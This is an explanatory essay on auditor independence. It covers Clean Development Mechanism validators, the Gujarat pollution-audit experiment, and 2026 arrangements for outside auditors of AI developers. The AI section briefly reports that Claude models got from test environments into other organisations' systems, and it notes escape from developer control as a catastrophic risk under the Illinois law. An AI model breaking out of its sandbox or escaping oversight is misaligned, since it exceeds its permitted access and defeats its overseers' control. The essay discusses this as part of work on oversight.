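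A vague rule could easily lead to a finding against a firm. DNV and SGS had both failed to define technical areas properly, and the Board had not defined them either. Copenhagen Countdown (2009), a blog from that year's climate conference, reported that validators meeting there in December recognised that inspectors might expect different things from different firms, and proposed to write a common definition. According to the blog, agreement would probably be difficult because each firm had already built its system for ensuring competence around its own concept of a technical area.

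The shortage of staff is harder to measure. Schneider and Mohr found that staff competence was an issue in all four suspensions. They also noted that projects within a sector could differ so much that an expert approved for the sector might know little about a particular plant. Meanwhile, requests for registration rose by almost 32% in the year to October 2009, according to the CDM Executive Board, and validators were working on about 2,900 further projects.

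By late 2009 the Board had accredited 27 firms, and the Accreditation Panel considered the shortage of firms over. A year later the validators' forum still complained of "severe capacity constraints" and warned of a possible crisis as 2012 approached. Both may have been right, since the Panel was counting firms and the forum was concerned about a shortage of people to do the work. The Board had increased the number of accredited firms partly by simplifying its procedure. A firm renewing its accreditation could now qualify for every sector through one successful on-site assessment, but this did not increase the number of experts it had.

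The validators also had an interest in this explanation. The forum made its complaints about capacity in a letter opposing a draft rule that would have held validators liable for excess credits even if they had not been negligent. It wanted them to be liable only for negligence. The letter defined negligence in one place as "wilful neglect or misconduct" and in another as a lack of competence or due care. Under the narrower definition, a firm that mistakenly let an unqualified person approve a project would not be liable.

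Critics were also suspicious of a request for a "materiality" rule, which would let validators ignore errors too small to matter. CDM Watch (2009) saw the request as an attempt to limit liability. The rule would have done that, but it might also have let validators spend less time on trivial errors and more on additionality.

The forum's best point was that the draft rule would give developers more reason to cheat. If a developer gave its validator false information, the validator would have to pay for the excess credits and the developer would keep them.

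### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Which validators fail | How they fail | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer payment | All of them, especially when a client offers repeat business | They decide close cases in the client's favour or approve projects they doubt | Someone other than the developer selects and pays the validator |
| Weak supervision | Firms that the Board rarely checks or is reluctant to suspend | They skip reviews, use cheap staff and give way to clients when detection is unlikely | More checks and more credible penalties |
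| Unclear rules and scarce staff | Firms that grow quickly or take on unfamiliar kinds of project | They make mistakes in both directions, mainly where rules are vague or the work is technical | Clearer rules, training and more time |

The most useful evidence would be how often validators rejected good projects compared with how often they approved bad ones. A validator that is confused or short of experts should sometimes make both mistakes, while one that wants to please its clients should rarely reject a good project. But negative opinions were not public, so nobody could make this comparison.

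Slow validations provide a little indirect evidence. Copenhagen Countdown reports that many had been open for an unreasonably long time, and that the validators discussed ending some by cancelling contracts or issuing negative opinions. This suggests that firms sometimes left a project open when they could have refused it. Payment by developers would explain this, because a delay offends a client less than a refusal. A staff shortage would also cause delays, but it should have delayed good projects as much as weak ones. The blog does not report which kind had stalled.

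A firm's size is of limited help in choosing between the explanations. A large validator has more to lose from a suspension, so it should be less willing to risk one for a single client, but the Board may also be more reluctant to suspend it. Three of the four suspended firms, DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD, were the largest in the market, which fits the idea that they were overstretched. The narrow spread of the ratings fits all three explanations.

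### A simple model of the validator's choice

Suppose a validator doubts that a project is additional and cares only about money. Let *G* be the profit from future business that it gains by approving the project, *p* the chance that the Board detects the bad approval and punishes it, and *L* the loss it then suffers. Approval pays if

*G* > *p* × *L*

All the figures in this example are invented. If *G* is $200,000, *p* is 5% and *L* is $2 million, the expected loss is $100,000, which is less than *G*, so the validator profits from leniency. If the Board raises *p* to 15%, the expected loss rises to $300,000 and the validator does better to refuse. The validator breaks even when *p* is 10%.

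The Board could also leave *p* at 5% and reduce the gain, *G*, to zero. The validator would then gain nothing from leniency and still face an expected loss of $100,000. Either changing who pays the validator or improving supervision can therefore prevent this kind of leniency, at least when the validator knows that the project is doubtful.

The model works less well for self-serving bias. A validator that sincerely believes the lower sales forecast doesn't think it is taking a risk, so a higher *p* may not change its mind. Removing *G* takes away its reason to favour the forecast. If much of the leniency was unconscious, changing who pays the validator would help more, relative to extra inspections, than the formula implies.

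Doubling *L* would require no new inspectors, unlike adding checks, but it could also deter careful validators, who still make mistakes. Five years of wrongly issued CERs from the hydro plant would cost about $8.4 million to replace. If a careful firm had a 2% chance of such a mistake, strict liability would cost it an average of $168,000 per project, so it would not take the job for a fee of, say, $50,000. The forum warned that some validators would leave the market and others would avoid risky projects and clients. It had an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports the warning unless the rule caps the liability or insurance spreads the cost.

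#### Saving money on staff

Now suppose that the Board pays the validator a fixed fee, so *G* is zero. The firm can still increase its profit by doing the work badly. If *S* is what it saves by not employing enough qualified people, skimping pays whenever

*S* > *p* × *L*

Suppose *S* is $150,000 a year and *p* is now the chance that the Board detects the poor work during that year. With *L* still at $2 million, skimping is profitable when *p* is 5%, because the expected loss is $100,000, but not when *p* is 15%, because the expected loss rises to $300,000. The formula does not include who pays the validator. The saving could be substantial in practice, since the CDM Accreditation Panel (2009) noted that applying for accreditation cost little compared with meeting the accreditation requirements and following the validation manual.

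A new payer could still affect this choice indirectly. The Offset Quality Initiative worried that competition for clients could lead validators to lower audit quality, and a fixed fee would remove the need to undercut rivals. The Board could also give less work to firms that performed badly. If a firm caught skimping lost another $2 million of future assignments, its expected loss at a 5% detection rate would double to $200,000, and skimping would no longer be profitable. But if the Board divided the work equally regardless of quality, a poor validator would be safer than before, because it could no longer lose clients over incomplete files.

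Unclear rules make skimping more attractive. Suppose the Board finds fault with careless work 15% of the time, but also with careful work 10% of the time, because its guidance is vague or has changed. If the penalty is the same, hiring good staff reduces the risk by only five percentage points. With *e* as the chance that the Board penalises careful work, skimping pays if

*S* > (*p* − *e*) × *L*

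The right-hand side is again $100,000, which is less than the $150,000 saved, so a detection rate that was high enough under clear rules is now too low. If decisions were as inconsistent as the validators complained, that inconsistency also weakened supervision.

Validators could also become too strict. If the Board punishes only bad approvals and a validator gains nothing by approving, its safest policy is to refuse every project that might cause trouble, including good ones. To prevent this, the Board would need to check some refusals as well.

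### The proposal that the Board hire validators

Lund wanted the Board to select and pay the validators. The Offset Quality Initiative proposed that a neutral party, such as the Board, assign validators to projects under a predetermined fee structure. The developer could still fund the validation through a standard charge paid to the Board. The Board would choose a qualified firm with no ties to the developer and pay it the same amount whatever it concluded.

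In December 2008, the Protocol's member countries had asked the Board to analyse ways of making validators more impartial and independent. The Board passed the task to the Accreditation Panel, which discussed it at a meeting that began ten days after the suspension of SGS. The Panel accepted that having the Board hire validators would remove any "potential temptations" and threats to impartiality. This overstated the benefit, since a developer could still offer a bribe and validators would still have an incentive to skimp. The Panel nonetheless raised six objections to the idea.

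The Panel's first concern was planning. A validator would not know how many projects it would receive, or in which sectors and regions, and the Board would not know which firms had staff available, so it might give a contract to a firm that could not do the work. But a validator competing for developers' business can't be sure of its future workload either. The Board could have asked firms to declare their capacity and signed contracts for a minimum amount of work. It was also well placed to forecast total demand, since validators published each design document at the start of a validation. And letting developers hire validators had not stopped firms from taking jobs without checking that they had the right people, as the missing contract reviews at DNV showed.

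The Panel also worried that the Board might appoint a validator with a conflict of interest because it would not know enough about the other business of the validator and its related companies. This objection is weak because the rules already required validators to declare their parent companies' CDM projects, and the Board could have asked for a fresh declaration before each assignment. The Panel's preferred reform would have banned firms from validating for clients to whom they or a related body had provided other services, which depended on the same information.

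Legal liability was a more serious problem. If the Board rejected a project because of the validator's incompetence, the developer might hold the Board responsible for having imposed that validator. Contracts could have made the validator liable, and accreditation already required insurance. But a developer that had no say in the choice would have a stronger grievance than one that had hired the firm itself. The Panel did not treat the problem as insurmountable, since elsewhere in the report it recommended further study of a backup validator under direct contract to the Board.

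The Panel expected many disputes over the criteria for allocating projects. A lottery among qualified firms would leave little to argue about, but it would give weak firms as much work as good ones. Allocation by performance would reward quality, but firms would contest the scores. In 2009 the Board did not yet have working performance indicators, so it would probably have had to start with a lottery or rotation and rely on spot checks to deter skimping.

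Allocating validators fairly and transparently would also take substantial logistical work. In the year to October 2009, the Board considered 718 requests for registration and 510 for credits, or about 24 a week. Assigning a validator to each would have been much less work than the screening the secretariat already did, although validations that never led to a request would have needed an assignment too. But the Panel was concerned at the time about how long it took to hire secretariat staff, and the Board wrote in its annual report that experienced people were hard to recruit. A badly run system could have added months to a process that the countries already considered too slow.

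The last objection was that someone would have to work out how to pay the validators. Moving the money should not have been difficult, since developers already transferred registration fees directly to the UNFCCC, as the validators' submission of March 2010 describes. Setting the price would have been harder. If the fee was too low, validators would do less thorough work or turn it down, and a single rate would make remote or technically complex projects unattractive. In the same report, the Panel warned that a ceiling on validators' fees could reduce the supply of their services. A scale that varied by sector and location would have reduced this problem, but the Board would have needed good information about costs.

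The six objections mainly concern administration, and none shows that validators would have judged projects less accurately if the Board had hired them. The Panel did not compare the cost of solving the administrative problems with the harm from bad credits. Liability and the secretariat's lack of capacity were good reasons to start with a trial. The backup validator would have provided one, but only for projects stranded by a suspension.

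The list also omits two difficulties. The CDM's basic rules had project participants select the validator, so member countries would probably have had to amend them for the Board to hire validators instead. The Board was also not perfectly neutral, because the countries were pressing it to work faster and a cash charge on each CER it issued helped pay for the scheme's administration. Validators that depended on the Board for work might have learned to prioritize speed, unless it also rewarded them for finding problems.

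### The decision to keep developer hiring

The CDM Accreditation Panel recommended that developers continue to hire validators directly and that the Board allow only "competent and impartial" firms to operate in the market. It wanted to separate binding requirements from guidance in the accreditation standard and to publish a guidance document on impartiality. Its most substantial proposal was to ban validators from validating or verifying for clients that had received other services from them or a related body. Certification and similar independent assessments would not count as other services.

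The Panel had also considered barring validators and their related companies from all other work. It thought this would give "total confidence" in their independence but would exclude too many firms with useful experience. Even a total ban would have left the validation fee in place, so it probably would not have justified total confidence.

The narrower ban reduces *G* without eliminating it. Suppose $80,000 of the $200,000 gain in the example comes from consultancy by a sister company, and the rest from future validations and verifications. The ban would lower *G* to $120,000, but at a detection rate of 5% the expected loss is only $100,000, so leniency would still pay. The break-even detection rate would fall from 10% to 6%, which would make the Board's job easier. The ban would make no difference to a validator whose group sold nothing else to the client.

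In October 2009 the Board accepted the Panel's recommendations. *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Fiftieth Meeting Report* (2009) lists the revised standard, the guidance document and the ban for the countries to consider. It does not list the advice to keep developer hiring, perhaps because this required no action. It also does not discuss the six objections or give the Board's own reasons for keeping the system.

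The report notes the Panel's conclusion that validators' understanding of impartiality had "considerably improved" since the accreditation standard was adopted. The Panel had asked the inspectors who applied that standard for their views, but it cited no evidence that validators had started to refuse more projects. Five months later, the Board suspended TÜV SÜD, partly because of doubts that it could resist undue pressure.

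Validators objected even to the limited reform. According to Copenhagen Countdown, they agreed at their December meeting in Copenhagen that the new rule presented "a serious challenge" to firms in large groups that sold many other services. They decided to ask the Board for clarification.

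## What happened when auditors in Gujarat were assigned, paid and checked differently

Researchers cannot tell from the CDM's records how much developer payment mattered, because developers paid for nearly all the audits. Industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India, also hired and paid their own pollution auditors. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator and economists changed this for about half the eligible plants in two regions and left the rest under the old system. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results over the next two years.

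### The old system

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The court then required polluting plants to have an independent audit every year, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which pays for evaluations of development programmes, helped fund the experiment.

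An auditor visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

In practice the regulator considered the reports unreliable and made little use of them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an audit with all the required samples and laboratory tests would cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study. Auditors must therefore often have skipped some of the measurements.

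### Four changes made together

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the two largest cities in Gujarat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Fixed pay from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from the study's funds, whatever they reported. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
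3. **Backchecks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places and arrived unannounced, although auditors knew the odds of a backcheck.
4. **Accuracy-linked pay.** In the second year only, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks.

To calculate accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the two readings for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they varied:

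difference = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation

They averaged the differences for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the backchecks on average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

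In the simple model of a validator's choice, the first two changes reduced the gain from leniency, backchecks raised the chance of detection, and accuracy-linked pay meant that auditors who were caught earned less. If the selections were independent, an auditor that made up one reading at each of ten plants had only an 11% chance that none of the ten would be backchecked.

### False reports

Near the end of the second year, the backcheckers also visited a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen.

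Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. The backcheckers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit 73% of the time, compared with 19% for the backcheck readings. The auditors were evidently inventing numbers that looked acceptable without being suspiciously low. If plants had instead cleaned up just enough to pass, the backcheck readings would also have bunched below the limit.

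The pattern was similar across all the pollutants. The figures for the new system below are a rough calculation from the regression results of Duflo and colleagues:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 67% |
| According to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The finding that 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance comes from the 28.8-point gap. The new system reduced that gap by 81%. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and a backchecker will sometimes disagree, but these disagreements should go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

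The 29% figure is less certain for Gujarat as a whole because the researchers gave priority to old-system plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, to compare the same firms in both settings. Firms that worked only under the old system may have been better or worse. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

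The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better, and called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline. The direction of the result was easy to predict, but not its size. The objection to the baseline matters more to anyone applying the 81% elsewhere, because Gujarat's regulator hardly read its audit reports, whereas the CDM Executive Board eventually screened every request and sent most of them back. The CDM therefore probably had less crude fabrication to remove.

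### Pollution

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports this as a 28% reduction.

Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution fell slightly, which could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could also have been due to chance. The rise was small because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, and many remained over the limit.

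This fits the way the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70% of cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit. A truthful report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

The average reduction depends heavily on a few plants audited under the old system that had extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline statistically significant. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had bad records and high levels of other pollutants. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

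### The same auditors under both systems

Audit firms volunteered for the new system, so it might have attracted the more honest ones. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second).

Across all firms, a reading was 15 percentage points less likely to be reported as within the limit under the new system. Within the same firm, the difference was 18 points. The firms that gave false readings to clients who hired them reported many more violations at plants the researchers assigned them.

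This result shows that the new system did not just select better firms, and that the extra income did not simply make firms more careful everywhere. It also suggests that lack of skill was not the main problem in Gujarat, because the firms could evidently measure pollution when they had reason to. No comparable evidence exists for CDM validators, and inspectors did find gaps in their competence.

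The comparison has some weaknesses. When the researchers compared the same firms' readings directly with backchecks, they had much less data, and the improvement of 0.15 standard deviations was not statistically significant. A firm with several teams could also have sent its best one to the new-system plants. The fee for an audit was almost twice as high under the new system, so a firm that skipped the laboratory tests for 24,000 rupees might have done them for 45,000 even if the plant had still been paying, provided somebody was checking.

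### Payment or checking

The researchers applied the new system as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of changing who chose and paid the auditors from the effect of checking their work. A trial that tested each part separately would have needed more plants. Duflo and colleagues also expected some parts to have little effect alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients, even if a backcheck occasionally caught the auditor. And an assigned auditor would still cut corners if the fee did not cover the tests.

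The experiment provides some evidence on accuracy-linked pay because this pay began only in the second year. During the first year, reported pollution at new-system plants gradually fell compared with the other plants, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. At the start of the second year it suddenly rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old system. The obvious explanation is that auditors reported more of the pollution once their pay depended on accuracy.

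The timing was not random, however. The researchers had also just shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been and allocated the auditors again for the new year, so feedback may account for part of the jump. This analysis relies on what auditors reported rather than on errors, because the researchers had no first-year backchecks of plants under the old system.

Even so, the auditors were already receiving a fixed fee from the central pool when the jump happened, so independence from the plants had not been enough to make them fully accurate. Both the feedback and the bonus required backchecks. But the new-system auditors had reported higher pollution from the first season, before there was any set penalty for inaccuracy. They may have feared losing future work, or simply had no client to please.

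In the last season, audit firms that had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at plants still under the old system. Duflo and colleagues think these firms realised that backcheckers might now visit any of their clients. The old-system plants still chose and paid their auditors, so checking seems to have had some effect without a change of payer. The researchers describe this evidence as tentative, and it does not show that checking alone would have achieved the full improvement.

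### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012, but the changes also needed the High Court's consent and did not take effect until January 2015. According to J-PAL, new software then began to assign auditors at random, and plants paid a fixed price for their audits. Plants could no longer choose their auditor or bargain over the price, though they still paid for the audit. The Offset Quality Initiative had proposed a similar arrangement for the CDM.

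Gujarat did not adopt the backchecks. 3ie said on its page about the study that auditors would have their work "double-checked for accuracy", but when it followed up in 2019, officials were examining only the reports. A former official said that the regulator had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie thought the reason might be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Random assignment did continue, at least for a while. An order reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) provided for it in the 2020–21 audit year.

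Gujarat therefore created something close to the missing test of independent selection without backchecks, and did so statewide. But the lack of backchecks also meant that nobody could tell how accurate the reports were.

The best later evidence comes from the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, which reviewed the audit reports of 26 plants for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution, describes mismatches between the auditors' readings and those from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong because the auditors had not converted the units. The regulator had not raised the missing estimates with the auditors.

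These findings suggest that random assignment and set fees did not guarantee careful work. They don't show that auditors had gone back to favouring the plants, because the CAG did not say whether the mismatched readings were too low. Its sample also included power stations and refineries, which differ from the textile plants in the experiment. The regulator was also short of staff. The state had cut its posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, yet by 2020 the number of permits the regulator had granted was three and a half times the 2008 level.

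Odisha's regulator offered in a circular (OSPCB 2017) to exempt some moderately polluting industries from routine inspections if they submitted a yearly report from an auditor the regulator had picked at random. That would have replaced inspections with audits, whereas Gujarat used both. 3ie found that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied Gujarat's model, had changed its system by 2019.

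India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment in national rules. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines and have a designated agency monitor auditors' performance. They are unclear about who selects the auditors, because one rule requires random assignment while others refer to audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company responsible for the project. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. If companies can still choose their auditors for some audits, India will keep part of the conflict of interest that the experiment removed.

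### Town auditors in Italy and credit ratings

Italy changed who selected the auditor, but not the other things changed in Gujarat. Mayors appointed their own towns' auditors until 2011, and the government then introduced random assignment in stages, according to an early abstract of *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022). Vannutelli compared towns that had already switched with towns that had not. Towns with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and debt repayments, mainly by increasing their capacity to raise taxes.

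The improvement was larger where mayors had been most likely to influence their auditors, as one would expect if independence was the cause. It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests that an auditor with no ties to the town may be less biased but also less well informed. Assigned validators could have a similar problem if the Board picked firms that did not know the technology. Vannutelli's results concern towns' finances and do not directly measure whether the audits became more accurate.

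Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, differ in who pays them. Some charge investors, but most of the familiar conflict of interest arises when the borrower, known as the issuer, pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

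That pattern is more telling than the gap itself, because different methods could make two agencies disagree but would not obviously make the gap grow with the amount of business a client could offer. Companies that give an agency a lot of business may also be larger or harder to rate, however, so the study does not isolate the effect of payment as cleanly as a randomised trial would. Researchers who studied the CDM lacked the income figures to run this kind of test.

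Griffin and Tang (2011), also summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams within a single rating agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business of selling new ones, and disagreements between the teams predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked under the same payment arrangement, so the pressure on an auditor may depend on how the firm is organised internally as well as on who pays it.

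### Why a backcheck works for a chimney but not for additionality

A backcheck is useful because the second person measures the same thing as the first. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre and a backchecker finds 300 ten days later, the plant's emissions may have been unusually high that day. But random differences average out over many readings, so an auditor whose readings are far below the backchecks at plant after plant is almost certainly at fault, even if nobody knows the true level exactly.

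A second firm could repeat some of a CDM validator's work in the same way. It could read the electricity meter at the hypothetical hydro plant, look for the turbines, or ask the bank which sales forecast the developer had shown it. Most verification work can be checked this way, and so can many of the steps that inspectors found DNV and SGS had skipped.

Additionality is different because nobody can observe what would have happened without the credits. A second validator can only give another opinion, usually based on the same documents. Either validator may be wrong if they disagree, and both may have made the same mistake if they agree. Linking a validator's pay to the second opinion would reward it for predicting that opinion.

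Later sales can help a little in judging a validator's approvals. If a validator approved 30 hydro plants, each plant's sales over its first five years might typically be about 10% above or below an honest forecast. If those errors were independent, average sales across the 30 plants should be within about 4% of the forecast. If the plants instead sold 15% more than forecast on average, the validator had probably been accepting forecasts that were too low. A real test would need a wider margin because plants in the same region tend to have dry years at the same time, so their errors are not independent.

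Even this would show only that the forecast was biased. The higher sales would have made the hydro plant a good investment, but its developer might still have been unable to get a loan without the credits. Calel and colleagues came closer to observing what would have happened without the credits by comparing Indian wind farms, but they needed hundreds of farms and had to assume that the farms were comparable.

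The Board could have used random assignment and fixed pay for checks of additionality too, since neither requires measuring the truth, but it would have had more trouble finding out whether they worked. If it had assigned validators to a random half of all projects and let developers choose for the rest, it could have seen whether the assigned validators refused more projects. It could not have told from the refusals alone whether those validators were more honest or just more cautious.

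## Who hires, pays and checks AI evaluators in 2026

Six of the largest American AI companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. They promised this in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their executives signed with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, although later White House statements list Elon Musk's SpaceX instead of his xAI.

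The accord is voluntary. Illinois has passed a law that will make audits compulsory from 2028, and two members of Congress have drafted a bill under which the federal government would license the auditors. In all three arrangements the AI company hires its own auditor, but they differ in most other ways:

| | White House accord | Illinois law | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Audits compulsory from 2028 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
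| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The company, from a list of licensed firms |
| Main question for the auditor | Do the company's controls work as intended? | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Does it comply, and are its precautions adequate? |
| Who gets the report | A committee of the company's board | The state and the public, after the company's redactions | The federal regulator, directly from the auditor |
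| Highest fine for the company | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million per violation per day |

An AI evaluator can test a model, for instance by trying to make it help with a cyberattack, or audit the developer by checking whether staff follow the company's safety procedures. The accord and the Illinois law are mainly about audits.

### The White House accord

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

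1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
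4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The reference to break-ins came after Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment into other organisations' systems, and after Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents during their own tests.

Only the third layer involves outsiders. Under the passage quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which must then assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

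The company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer builds a filter meant to block 90% of requests for help with chemical weapons. If the filter does block 90%, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended, even if the 10% that get through are dangerous. The accord does call for "robust" controls in the first layer, and a conscientious auditor might comment on a weak target, but the auditor's task does not require such a comment.

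None of the four layers gives the auditor's report to anyone outside the company. The board committee is supposed to be independent, which may help if managers want to ignore a bad finding. But its members are still company directors, and regulators and customers would have to rely on the company to pass the findings on.

The government has not announced how it would enforce any of this. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", even though the agreement requires outside auditors. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission,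 the consumer protection agency, which might have been the natural choice to act if a company broke a public promise.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so for now the audited companies will write many of the standards used to audit them. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start".

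### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by 31 December. Each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" for its board committee to meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

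The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The word "hire" rules out an unpaid arrangement, for example with a university, which "partner with" could have meant. The companies will presumably pay the auditor themselves, since no other source of money has been announced.

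"Monitor model safety" also sounds like a larger job than the accord describes. An auditor could check a company's controls mostly from documents, interviews and logs, but monitoring a model's safety might require testing it. The statement may only be a loose summary of the accord. If it isn't, the companies have less than a month to find and hire firms with quite different skills.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees could therefore review compliance in January and hear nothing from the auditors except that they have been hired. This would not matter much if proper reports followed in the spring, but a company could also let its first audit run indefinitely without missing a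 deadline.

### Who counts as an auditor

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, considers the third layer a serious loophole. In an opinion article in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

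Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, the service Desai is writing about, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. Desai's description of the gap is still accurate.

She gives two examples of how an audit could mislead people. In the first, the firm that evaluates a company's controls also helped to design them. In the second, the evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. If a company asks an auditor to look only at its defences against hackers, the report can be accurate but contain no information about biological weapons.

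Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships with a company before they start work, to use defined criteria and to explain their methods. She wants other experts to review the quality of their work, and she wants their reports to state what they left out. She favours accreditation "where appropriate" and wants the requirements to be affordable for smaller developers. She also thinks an audit needs knowledge of how models behave and can be attacked, as well as experience in examining a company's controls and evidence, and that few people have both.

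These proposals would make conflicts of interest easier to see but would leave the developer in charge of hiring, which Desai treats as the normal arrangement.

Desai cites, as an example of progress, a joint product of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, a common type of report on a company's security controls, with technical tests of the agents that are repeated every quarter. This addresses the need for several kinds of expertise and the speed at which AI systems change, but, as she says, it cannot by itself make the assessors independent.

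### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar transparency laws, but the law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither requires an independent audit.

The audits apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Such a company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.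 The law counts only certain causes, such as help with making a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, the developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

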